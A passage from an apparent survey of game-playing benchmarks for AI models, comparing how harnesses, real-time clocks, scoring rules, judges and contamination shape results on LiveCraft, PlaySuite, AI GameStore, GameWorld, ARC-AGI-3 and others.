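- In *LastStand*, where floor tiles fall away one at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.15 to 0.25. Standing still is a good strategy there, so fewer actions mean fewer chances to step into a hole.

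Paused play is a fair way to test decisions. It overstates how well a slow model would do in most games that keep running.

### Minecraft in real time

In LiveCraft's main setting, the game keeps running between the model's actions. The model receives a screenshot, holds keys or moves the mouse for up to 20 seconds of game time, and then receives another screenshot. On average, 14 to 44 seconds of game time pass between actions, and zombies keep attacking during that time. Eight "survival stages" and one ten-hour run follow the usual path through *Minecraft*, from chopping wood to defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Another 70 tasks use maps made by players, including mazes, puzzles and jumping courses. The standard set, LiveCraft-Lite, has the eight stages, the long run and 20 maps.

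A program checks the game's state for specific achievements, such as crafting a furnace, and a survival task's score is the share of checks passed. Xie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, all at medium reasoning effort. None completed any of the 29 tasks. Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 17.0 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored lowest, with 7.3.

GPT-6 Astra came last partly because it usually stopped playing early. In all 16 stage runs with screenshots, half in real time and half paused, it quit on its own after 5 to 56 of its 120 minutes. In settings where it kept playing, it got about as far as the others. Its score therefore reflects persistence as much as skill. A question set would never reveal this, since every question ends after one answer.

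Partial credit can also be misleading. On the stage where the player looks for an underground stronghold, three models scored 50 by crafting and throwing the items that point the way, but none of them reached the stronghold. In one of these runs, GLM-5.3-flash worked out the right direction but got lost among trees in the dark. It died 11 times and never came closer than 800 blocks to the stronghold.

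Xie and colleagues then changed one thing at a time on the eight survival stages, with the game paused between actions. "State" is a text readout of the player's position, health, inventory and the block in view. "Text" replaces the pictures with a written description of the surroundings. "Tools" replaces keyboard and mouse controls with commands such as "mine this block".

| What the model gets | How it acts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash |
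|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keys and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Screenshots and state | Keys and mouse | 55.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Text | Keys and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Screenshots | Tools | 32.6 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Text | Tools | 81.0 | 75.7 | 70.5 | 45.2 |

All four models improved when a text readout gave them their position and inventory alongside the screenshots. Three improved further when the screenshots were removed, which suggests that reading the scene was a bigger problem for them than lacking information about it. Opus 5.5 did best with both screenshots and the readout, so it was getting useful information from the screenshots. Tools helped little with screenshots, because the model still had to find the block it wanted to mine, but they helped three of the models a great deal with text. Each number comes from one run per stage,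 so differences of a few points mean little.

With pausing alone, Opus 5.5 rose from 30.3 to 38.4 on the stages, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 27.7 to 21.0. These comparisons are not quite fair to paused play because each run is limited to two real hours. Paused runs covered 3 to 19 minutes of game time on average, and real-time runs covered 23 to 107. The paused models died much less often, partly because they had less game time.

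### Improvement between attempts

People usually play a game more than once, working out why they lost and perhaps watching a better player before they try again. A model's weights don't change between attempts, so any lesson has to be included as text in the next prompt. GameVerse and OmniGameArena both measure how much such lessons help.

In GameVerse, the model first plays without help. It then watches a video of its failure and an expert's walkthrough, writes down what it should do differently, and plays again with those notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over the 15 games rose from about 30 to 37, and GPT-4o mini's rose by less than two points. Human beginners, who also reviewed failures and tutorials, rose from 69 to 89. Nearly half of Gemini's gain came from one game, *Snake*, where its score rose from 24.2 to 68.4. In *Genshin Impact*, none of the seven models gained anything, while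 the beginners gained 25 points.

"Learning from failure" is only part of what this measures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues separated the two videos for two models on three games, using high-level commands instead of raw mouse and keyboard input:

| Notes based on | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| Its own failure | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| The expert's video | 61.9 | 62.9 |
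| Both | 65.5 | 76.7 |

GPT-4o mini improved mostly from the expert, which is closer to following instructions than to learning from experience, while Qwen3-VL-32B improved mostly from its own mistakes. A single figure for improvement would not show this difference.

OmniGameArena has a model review its own play instead of relying on an expert. The model plays five games, reads through the recordings, lists what went wrong and writes a short set of tips for itself. A separate model rejects tips that amount to memorizing the map. After ten rounds, the researchers plot the average score of each round, $S_r$, as a curve. They did this for four models on *LastStand* and on *SharedFloor*, a game in which two copies of a model fill orders together.

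On *LastStand*, all four models improved greatly. The researchers then gave the best tips to the same model on three changed versions of the game. The table shows the change in score, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | First round | Practiced version | New random seed | Groups of tiles fall | Tiles follow the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | +0.64 | +0.28 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
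| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.31 | +0.62 | −0.10 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.42 | +0.54 | +0.29 | +0.42 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.23 | +0.70 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

The tips explain the differences. Opus 4.6 wrote that its default should be "absolute stillness", which works when tiles fall one at a time but fails when a whole group drops at once. GPT-5.5 advised itself to move briefly, stop and look again, which works in both versions. GPT-5.5 gained the least on the practiced game but had the best results elsewhere, so a benchmark that reported only that gain would have ranked it last.

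The gains on *SharedFloor* were much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.08. The gain on the practiced game is the best of ten rounds minus the first round, so noise would usually make it positive even if a model didn't improve at all. GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.036 over five games, which gives each round's average a standard error of about 0.016. The best of ten such averages would be about 0.025 above the true value by luck, and GPT-5.5's reported gain was 0.020. The results on changed versions, all 12 of them positive, are better evidence because the researchers had already chosen the tips.

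The curves also show that scores can fall with more practice. On *LastStand*, the two Opus models scored 0.40 and 0.52 lower in their last round than in their best. PokeGym's later version also measures improvement, using a method that revises a model's visual aids, strategy notes and action shortcuts over ten rounds. The method raised GPT-5.4's score from 37.2% to 60.2%, but on the same tasks from the same starting points, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to a new task.

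A question with one stored answer can't measure this kind of learning, because if a tester marks an answer wrong and asks again, the model has one fewer option and could improve by elimination. A generator such as GameQA's could test learning from corrections by showing a model the worked solution to one board and then asking about a new one. But the model still wouldn't make choices and learn from their results. It couldn't, for example, develop a habit of standing still and later find out that the habit is dangerous.

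### Pokémon runs as case reports

The best-known example of a model finishing a commercial game took place outside any benchmark. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* on *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, a stream run by a developer known as Joel Z. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues report that the harness included tools for pathfinding and memory management, navigation overlays, and game-specific hints. They also report that the prompts changed several times during the run and that the model sometimes received direct instructions.

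The same model scored 0% on *Pokémon Crystal*, a very similar game, in VideoGameBench. It failed to reach the first checkpoint, which is getting a Pokémon. Pokémon games wait for the player, so slow replies can't explain the difference, which Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues attribute to their stricter rules. The length of the attempt probably also mattered, since their *Crystal* run cost $4.78 before it ended.

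The *Pokémon Blue* run shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with enough tools and some human guidance, can finish a long game. Like a medical case report on one patient, a single run cannot show how often this would happen or what caused it. We cannot tell how much the model contributed, because there was no run with the same tools and a different model, or with the same model and fewer tools.

LiveCraft shows how much tools can affect scores. In the ten-hour *Minecraft* run, Opus 5.5 scored 32.9 with screenshots, keys and mouse. With tools that find paths, collect materials and fight the dragon automatically, it scored 89.5 in real time. With the game also paused between calls, it scored 96.1 and defeated the dragon. The same tools raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 15.8 to 77.6 in real time, so comparing an assisted run of DeepSeek with an unassisted run of Opus would wrongly rank DeepSeek higher.

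Chance adds to the problem. If a model and its harness finish a game in only one attempt in 20, people are still likely to hear about the successful one. Even without selective reporting, two equally good models that each finish half the time will have different results in half of all one-run comparisons.

David Hershey also streamed Claude playing Pokémon in 2025. To rank the two models, the developers would need to give both the same game version, tools and stopping rules, record every human intervention, and run each model several times.

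## Large collections of games and the supply of new ones

Guides to well-known games end up in models' training data, so live benchmarks need a steady supply of unfamiliar games. Most of the live benchmarks above have fewer than 40 games. Among projects from 2026, PlaySuite collects thousands of existing games, AI GameStore uses a language model to rebuild popular ones, and Gym-Anything-RT uses AI agents to write new ones.

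### Collecting small games

Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, describe how they built PlaySuite:

1. **Crawl.** They started from 1.7 million games on itch.io, where independent developers publish their work, and 1,460 from PyWeek, a contest to write a game in Python.
2. **Filter.** They kept games that players rated above 3 out of 5. Itch.io games also needed at least five ratings, had to be free and finished, and had to run on Linux or in a web browser.
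3. **Sandbox.** A downloaded game is a stranger's program and could be harmful. A scanner gave each itch.io file a risk score, based on signs such as password protection. The team set the riskiest files aside and ran the rest without network access.
4. **Test.** They launched each candidate to check that it worked. They dropped another 342 games that they couldn't evaluate reliably, including 225 that their software couldn't pause.

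About 17,500 games run under this system, and the benchmark uses 5,734 of them, nearly all from itch.io.

In every game, the model receives a screenshot, the title, the genre and whatever instructions the developer wrote, and it replies with a key press or mouse action. If the developer listed no controls, the model has to work them out. The game pauses while the model computes. On itch.io games, the model acts once every three seconds of game time for 300 seconds, or about 100 actions.

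### One scale for thousands of games

GameWorld has 34 games, few enough for researchers to write a program for each that reads the result from the game's variables. *FlashAdventure* (2025), also with 34 games, uses a list of milestones for each game, which a person can write in 10 to 15 minutes with a walkthrough. Writing these lists for PlaySuite's 5,734 games would take between 960 and 1,430 hours, and many small games probably have no walkthrough. As in V-MAGE, raw points can't be used to compare results across games either.

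Varghese and colleagues therefore score events that can happen in almost any game. The judge, a small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, watches a recording at one frame per second and reports which events it can see and when. A fixed rule then assigns the highest level whose condition holds:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | A victory screen or closing credits appear |
| 3, Substantial | The player completes a checkpoint or objective, or both reaches a new area and raises a score |
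| 2, Partial | The player reaches a new area or raises a score or resource |
| 1, Minimal | The game visibly responds to the player, with at least two different interactions |
| 0, None | None of these |

These levels are ordinal, with an order but no fixed distance between them. In a Sokoban game with no score display, a model that makes the puzzle unsolvable by pushing the box against the wrong wall gets level 1, as does one that stops one push short of the solution. If the second model makes that push and a "level clear" message appears, it goes straight to level 3.

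The average over many games is harder still to interpret. A model would average 1.0 if it reached level 1 in every game, or if it finished a quarter of the games and did nothing in the others. Varghese and colleagues warn against treating the average as the fraction of a game completed. Runs also last only about five minutes, so a model can't reach level 4 in a long game however well it plays. The share of runs that reach at least level 2 is easier to understand.

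That share depends on the kind of game as well as on skill. Across the 14 models, it was 27.1% for simulation games and 10.0% for puzzles. This may be partly because money or resources accumulate in many simulation games with little help from the player, and the rule counts any visible increase.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Six people rated 60 recordings without knowing which model was playing. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

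$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Here, disagreement is the squared distance between two ratings, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The six people reached 0.624, and adding the judge as a seventh rater lowered this to 0.605.

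The drop in agreement looks small partly because 15 of the 21 pairs among the seven raters don't include the judge. If chance disagreement stays the same, agreement between the judge and the people has to be about 0.56 to pull the total down to 0.605. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions, and agreement among the people alone is also below that. Five minutes of an unfamiliar game are apparently hard to rate, even by concrete events.

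The judge was within one level of a person's rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. This is a lenient test on a five-level scale, because a judge that gave every recording level 1 would pass whenever a person chose 0, 1 or 2. In the main itch.io runs without history, no model reached level 2 or higher in more than 19.5% of games, so such a judge would be within one level of the official rating more than 80% of the time. On the 60 recordings, two of the alternative judges did no better than about that, with Molmo2-8B within one level in 81.2% of comparisons and the much larger Gemma-4-31B in 77.3%.

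The judge's random errors mostly cancel out in an average over 5,630 games, but if it consistently misses some kinds of progress, a difference of 0.02 between two models could come from the judge.

More specific questions seem to make judging easier. In *FlashAdventure*, the judge is an agent that takes over the controls after the tested model stops. In a detective game, for example, it can open the notebook to see how many suspects the model has found. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 94% of 300 samples, and it had the most trouble with milestones that required counting several items. This approach needs a milestone list for every game, and it doesn't suit fast action games, where the situation changes as soon as the judge starts to play.

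### Results for fourteen open models

PlaySuite's results cover only downloadable models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how proprietary systems such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform. The table shows results for six of the 14 models on the itch.io games. "History" is a record of the last three steps.

| Model | Average level, no history | Average level, with history | Runs at level 2 or higher, no history |
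|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.71 | 1.02 | 17.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 15.1% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 15.1% |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 8.4% |

Nine of the 14 models did worse with history, and four did better. Qwen3-Omni leads without history, and Gemma-4-26B leads with it. In one recording, the smaller Gemma-3 recognized that the instructions called for the arrow keys but kept pressing "d", which did nothing.

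Slow control explains little of the weakness. On the PyWeek games, acting three times a second instead of once every three seconds raised the average only from 0.86 to 0.93. The results include no human scores, so it's unclear how far an ordinary player would get in five minutes.

With so many games, the researchers could also test how many a benchmark needs. They drew random samples and compared each sample's ranking of the models with the full one:

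| Games in the sample | Median rank correlation with the full ranking | Samples that found the same best model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.846 | 49.0% |
| 200 | 0.937 | 55.5% |
| 500 | 0.969 | 70.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.987 | 87.5% |

Fifty games are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the model ranked first is the wrong one about half the time. Even with 2,000 games, only 45.5% of samples recovered the same top three. Many of these models perform similarly, and ranking models with larger differences would take fewer games. Still, a live benchmark with 10 or 15 games can't determine which of several closely matched models is best.

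### Rebuilding popular games

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) start from games that people already enjoy. They took 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the online computer game store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated whether each game would work as a short browser game with a score, and 100 games remained after this step.

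Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. A language model wrote tests and fixed the bugs they revealed. One of the researchers then played the game and told the model in plain words what to change, on average 4.7 times. The process took about 30 minutes per game.

Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so about 11 people played each game. The seven models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. On a scale where the median human score is 100, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8.

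This figure is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down sharply. A score of zero counts as 1, and the result is the hundredth root of the product of all 100 scores. A model that scored 25 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35 would get $25^{0.65}$, or about 8.1, although its ordinary average would be 16.6. The actual results were similar, with models making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and mostly reaching 10–30% of the human level on the rest. The abstract's statement that the best models stayed below 10% on most games doesn't fit this breakdown well.

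Ten of the 100 games are public and the other 90 are secret. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ten with a harness that stores every frame and lets the model look back at any of them. Three runs scored 120, 149 and 140, above the human median of 100. These scores don't mean that the model beat the human median in most of the games, since 1,000 in one game and 100 in the other nine would give an overall score of 126. Still, no model had scored above 9 on the same ten games in early 2026.

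### Games written by agents

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, leave nearly all of the construction to GPT-6 Astra. Copies of the model take on four jobs:

- Survey agents search research papers, puzzles, videos and social media for ideas.
- Creator agents write each minigame, along with a solver that reads the game's hidden state and wins using the same controls as a player. If the solver wins, the game is solvable and its scoring works.
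- Audit agents check the game without being able to change it. They look for ways to avoid acting in real time, such as a brake that stops the moving parts.
- Review agents set the difficulty and label the abilities that each game requires.

The researchers reviewed the first 15 games by hand and used them as the standard for the rest.

The collection has 100 real-time minigames, each with a counterpart that poses the same task without time pressure. Both versions come in five difficulty levels and two control schemes, which makes 2,000 configurations. In one game, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating keyboard, and a key will have moved by the time a slow model clicks.

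At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of the real-time games and 66% of their counterparts, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5% and 57%. The researchers could also slow the clock of the real-time games:

| Speed of the game | GPT-6 Astra's success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model computes | 75% |

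The tasks are the same in every row, so most of Astra's failures at normal speed come from slow replies. When Astra could also write and run code, its success rate at normal speed rose to 31%. In the keyboard game, its script found the moving keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, so the model itself did not have to see or act in time.

One of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, solved 9 of 20 at normal speed. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the human lead over Astra is clear but its size is uncertain. The researcher failed more than half the games, which suggests that they are more like tests than games people would choose to play.

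Astra wrote the games, audited them and got the best score. It may find a layout or set of rules easier to understand if another copy of Astra designed it. Its nine-point lead over Opus 5.5 on the counterparts could reflect this or greater ability. Games written by a different company's model would help separate the two explanations.

### Novelty, quality and cost

The fourth source of new material is a program that generates levels, as in NetHack, or boards, as in GameQA.

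| Method | What is new | Main check on quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting (PlaySuite) | The games are old but little known | Player ratings and a test launch | Computing time to run thousands of games |
| Rebuilding with AI (AI GameStore) | Code and graphics, with familiar rules | A person plays and asks for fixes | About 30 minutes per game |
| Writing with AI (Gym-Anything-RT) | Tasks, often based on known puzzles | A solver program and an audit agent | Computing time for the agents |
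| Generating levels (NetHack, GameQA) | Layouts, with the same rules | A search program, where one exists | Almost nothing per level |

Checks on quality tend to reduce novelty. People who play and rate games also write about them, so AI GameStore's threshold of 10,000 reviews selects famous games. Ying and colleagues showed people clips of the new versions and the originals, and these viewers rated the similarity of the rules at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games. This similarity shows that the conversion worked, but it also means that advice about the original may help a model play the copy.

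People can make a rebuilt game differ more from the original by changing its rules. Two students each played some of 30 rebuilt games and suggested a rule change for each one. In a game where a mouse collects cheese, the cat originally walked along one platform. In the new version, it chases the mouse through the whole space but can only see along its line of sight, so the player has to consider what the cat knows. The researchers haven't yet tested models on these variants.

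AI GameStore is quick enough to replace regularly. Making 100 new games at 30 minutes each takes about 50 hours, and a new human baseline, with 106 people playing for 20 minutes each, adds about 35 hours. PlaySuite needs no new games built, but every model has to play all of it. The itch.io games took Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 340 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Proprietary models would cost more. At the $4.50 per attempt that GPT-6 Astra cost in Gym-Anything-RT, one pass through PlaySuite would cost about $26,000.

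Generated levels are the easiest to produce and the least novel. *EMemBench* (2026), a memory benchmark, generates its questions from the tested model's own play, so no question exists before the test. A later model could still learn the benchmark's templates, as with GameQA.

### Memorized walkthroughs

The best evidence that contamination changed a game score comes from *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. Fans have posted transcripts of the game online. *Lmgame Bench* measured how closely each model's output resembled these transcripts and found that models with closer matches tended to score higher. When the paper masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason explicitly, this link disappeared and the ranking of the models changed to match the quality of their reasoning.

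This is strong evidence that recall affected the ranking, but it doesn't show by how much. The researchers made three changes at once, and explicit reasoning could have changed the ranking by itself. The link was clearest in a subset of only six models. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the same team asked models to put shuffled frames of the first level in order. A few did moderately well, but doing well on this task didn't predict how far a model got in the game.

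Knowing a game's solution helps only if the model can carry it out. *FlashAdventure* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for prior exposure by asking about specific situations in its games. GPT-4o showed signs of exposure on three of ten questions and Claude on none, yet Claude played better. Another test gave Claude the subtasks it needed, much as a memorized walkthrough would. In a Sherlock Holmes game, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without these hints and all the milestones in 758 turns with them. In an escape game with difficult visual patterns, it didn't reach the first milestone even with the hints. As models get better at carrying out plans, leaked walkthroughs will probably raise scores more than they did in 2025.

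PlaySuite relies on obscure games to limit contamination. Varghese and colleagues expect most of the games to be unfamiliar to current models, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination, since the games, their descriptions and some of their source code are public. They could check whether the games are familiar by asking models to name them from screenshots, as Lin and colleagues did for OmniGameArena.

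New games, such as OmniGameArena's, are better at first because models are less likely to have trained on them, but this advantage shrinks once the games are public. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after AI GameStore's ten public games, and Han and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model trained on them. Its scores above the human median could come from a better model, a better harness or prior exposure.

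Researchers could test that last explanation by running the same model and harness on AI GameStore's 90 private games and comparing the scores with those on its ten public games. Only a large gap would be convincing, because ten games give a rough estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.0 on the public ten, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 18.9, and 7.5 on all 100. The public games also demand more planning than the full set (2.2 against 0.95 on a five-point scale). VideoGameBench also uses secret games, but secrecy has a practical limit, because testing a proprietary model usually means sending screenshots of the games to the company that trains it.

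## Experiments that change the software around the model

Both the model and the harness were new when GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on AI GameStore's public games, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. *Lmgame Bench* makes this easy because researchers can switch its harness's perception, memory and reasoning modules on and off separately. If a model's score jumps when the perception module supplies the board as text, the model was having trouble reading the picture, and if it jumps with the memory module, the model was losing track of the game. Tests of 13 models on six games found weaknesses in reading the game's state from images, reflecting on earlier moves, reasoning about space and time, and working with long histories.

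Testing one module at a time can be misleading because a module's effect may depend on the others. In LiveCraft, high-level tools helped Claude Opus 5.5 a great deal when it played from text but not at all when it played from screenshots, so a test with only screenshots would have missed the benefit. Testing every combination of three modules would avoid this problem, but with 13 models and six games it would take 624 runs ($2^3 \times 13 \times 6$) before any repeats.

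### Scores read from the game's variables

GameWorld puts every model in the same harness and then varies parts of it. Ouyang and colleagues added code to each of the 34 browser games that passes variables such as lives, coins and coordinates to the scoring program. There are 233 of these variables, about seven per game. Each of the 170 tasks has a starting value $b$ and a target $\tau$, and the program records the best value $q^{\max}$ that the model reaches within 100 actions:

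$$\text{progress} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{q^{\max} - b}{\tau - b}\right)$$

The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the task is to collect 20 coins, starting from none. If the model collects seven, dies, restarts and collects five, its progress is 7/20, or 0.35, because only its best attempt counts.

This kind of scoring avoids the errors of a model judge, but a person still has to choose which variable to measure. For example, counting boxes on targets would give the same score to a one-box Sokoban puzzle that is nearly solved and one that has been made unsolvable.

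Two computer science graduate students played under the same limit of 100 actions. The one who had never seen the games reached 64.1% progress, and the one who had practiced reached 82.6%. The best model in the 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 41.9%. It completed 21.2% of the tasks, while the students completed 55.3% and 77.1%, respectively.

Some of the models' progress probably takes little skill. In the runner games, where a character moves forward and has to avoid obstacles, all the models scored between 49.0% and 55.6%, including one with only seven billion parameters. The results include no score for random play, which would show how much progress a model can make without skill.

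### Two ways to control a game

A model tested in GameWorld can act through two interfaces. With the computer-use interface, it presses keys and clicks on coordinates. With the other, it picks a named command such as "move left" or "jump", and a fixed program turns the command into key presses.

Five models played with both interfaces, and the largest difference in overall progress was 1.8 points. To measure how much scores vary between runs, Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with two Qwen3-VL models on each interface. The standard deviation of overall progress was between 0.5 and 1.1 points, so two runs of the same system would often differ by a point or more, and the 1.8-point gap could easily be chance.

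The reruns also reversed the order of two Qwen models. In the single runs with keys and mouse, the 235-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion one by 31.4% to 30.8%. Averaged over ten runs, the smaller model was ahead by 30.9% to 30.4%. The two are about equally good at these games.

Named commands made no difference in GameWorld, though tools helped a lot in Minecraft, because the two benchmarks have different rules. A GameWorld command stands for one simple action, and the harness rejects any command that bundles several decisions. In Minecraft, "mine this block" handles aiming and holding the button down for the model.

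GLM-4.6V had trouble with named commands. It wasted 8.3% of its actions, mostly because its replies contained no usable command, while most other models wasted almost none. This typically happens when a model answers in ordinary prose or reasons for so long that the harness cuts off the reply.

### Memory length and the clock

Ouyang and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds they gave the large Qwen model. Each round includes the screenshot, the model's reasoning and its action.

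| Earlier rounds | Progress, named commands | Seconds per step | Progress, keys and mouse | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.5 | 30.3% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 30.1% | 6.8 | 29.0% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 8.6 | 28.7% | 12.8 |

They conclude that memory helps a little with named commands and hurts with keys and mouse, perhaps because a list of past key presses is harder to interpret than a list of named moves. The 0.6-point rise is too small to distinguish from chance. The 1.6-point fall is about one and a half times the typical difference between two runs, so it is suggestive at best. The evidence that memory takes more time is much clearer.

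In the default version of GameWorld, the game pauses while the model computes. The real-time version, GameWorld-RT, keeps it running. These are the results for the two Qwen models, with the paused scores averaged over ten runs:

| Model and interface | Paused | Real time | Seconds per step in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, keys and mouse | 30.4% | 33.2% | 6.2 |
| 235B, named commands | 30.1% | 34.0% | 6.4 |
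| 30B, keys and mouse | 30.9% | 33.0% | 2.4 |
| 30B, named commands | 30.7% | 32.9% | 3.4 |

All four scores are higher in real time, but Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing them with the paused scores because the real-time runs last longer. A paused run has 100 actions, usually of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds each, for a total of 20 to 50 seconds of play. In real time, the same 100 actions take between four and 11 minutes, at 2.4 to 6.4 seconds per step. The model therefore has longer to make progress, and the extra deaths have little effect on its score because only its best attempt counts.

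If a model takes $N$ actions that last $d$ seconds each and needs $\ell$ seconds to compute each one, the game runs for $Nd$ seconds if it pauses while the model computes and $N(d+\ell)$ seconds in real time. A comparison of paused and real-time play can therefore hold either the number of actions or the game time constant, but not both. GameWorld holds the number of actions constant, while OmniGameArena's *SoloCraft*, which has a deadline, holds the game time constant. VideoGameBench Lite changed the list of games as well as the clock. The slowed-down minigames of Gym-Anything-RT are better evidence that slow replies hurt performance.

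### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

The largest known harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its games are turn-based, so slow replies do no harm. At each step, the model gets a 64-by-64 grid of numbers, each standing for one of 16 colors, and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model isn't given the rules, a list of objects or the goal. If Sokoban were one of the games, the model would have to discover by experiment that one patch of color moves, that it can push another, and that the goal is to push the second onto a third. The official harness sends the grid as text, so the official scores don't measure vision.

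The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). About ten people who had never seen a game played it, and the baseline for a level, $h$, is the upper median of the number of actions among those who finished that level. If the model needs $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 25 scores 0.64, one that takes 40 scores 0.25, and one that takes 10 gets the maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. In a game with three levels, a model that finishes only the first two gets at most $(1+2)/(1+2+3)$, or 50%, however few actions it takes.

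A score of 100% is better than an ordinary player would get, because the baseline leaves out people who got stuck and squaring greatly lowers the score for slow play. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores come from three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public games, ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, and a Kaggle competition uses a hidden set. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so scores from different sets aren't comparable.

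Scores on the public and semi-private sets are easy to mix up. A news report in The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compares 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own setup with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The first figure is from the public games, and the second appears to be from the semi-private set. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% with the official harness.

### Two settings that tripled a score

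In the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring errors that explained the low scores, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When OpenAI's engineers later looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, that model also seemed confused. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to two features of the official harness.

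First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which left room for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each. An action that triggers an animation can return up to seven grids, so six such actions could fill the space. By comparison, first-time human players needed about 685 actions per game on average.

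OpenAI reran the public games with its own programming interface, which keeps the model's reasoning between actions and summarizes old messages instead of deleting them (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so either could account for most of the gain.

OpenAI benefits when its models look good, but its account is specific and easy to check. It shows a weakness of error analyses like the earlier one, because someone who reads the transcript of a model that keeps forgetting its plans will probably blame the model, even if the harness deleted the plans. OpenAI reports the experiment for a newer model, so it doesn't show that the earlier analysis was wrong about GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

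### GPT-6 Astra with and without its past reasoning

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects, while the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The adapter therefore does much the same as OpenAI's two settings.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from September 2026, the model's best scores on the semi-private set were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. These two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort. The full results allow an equal comparison (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

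| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
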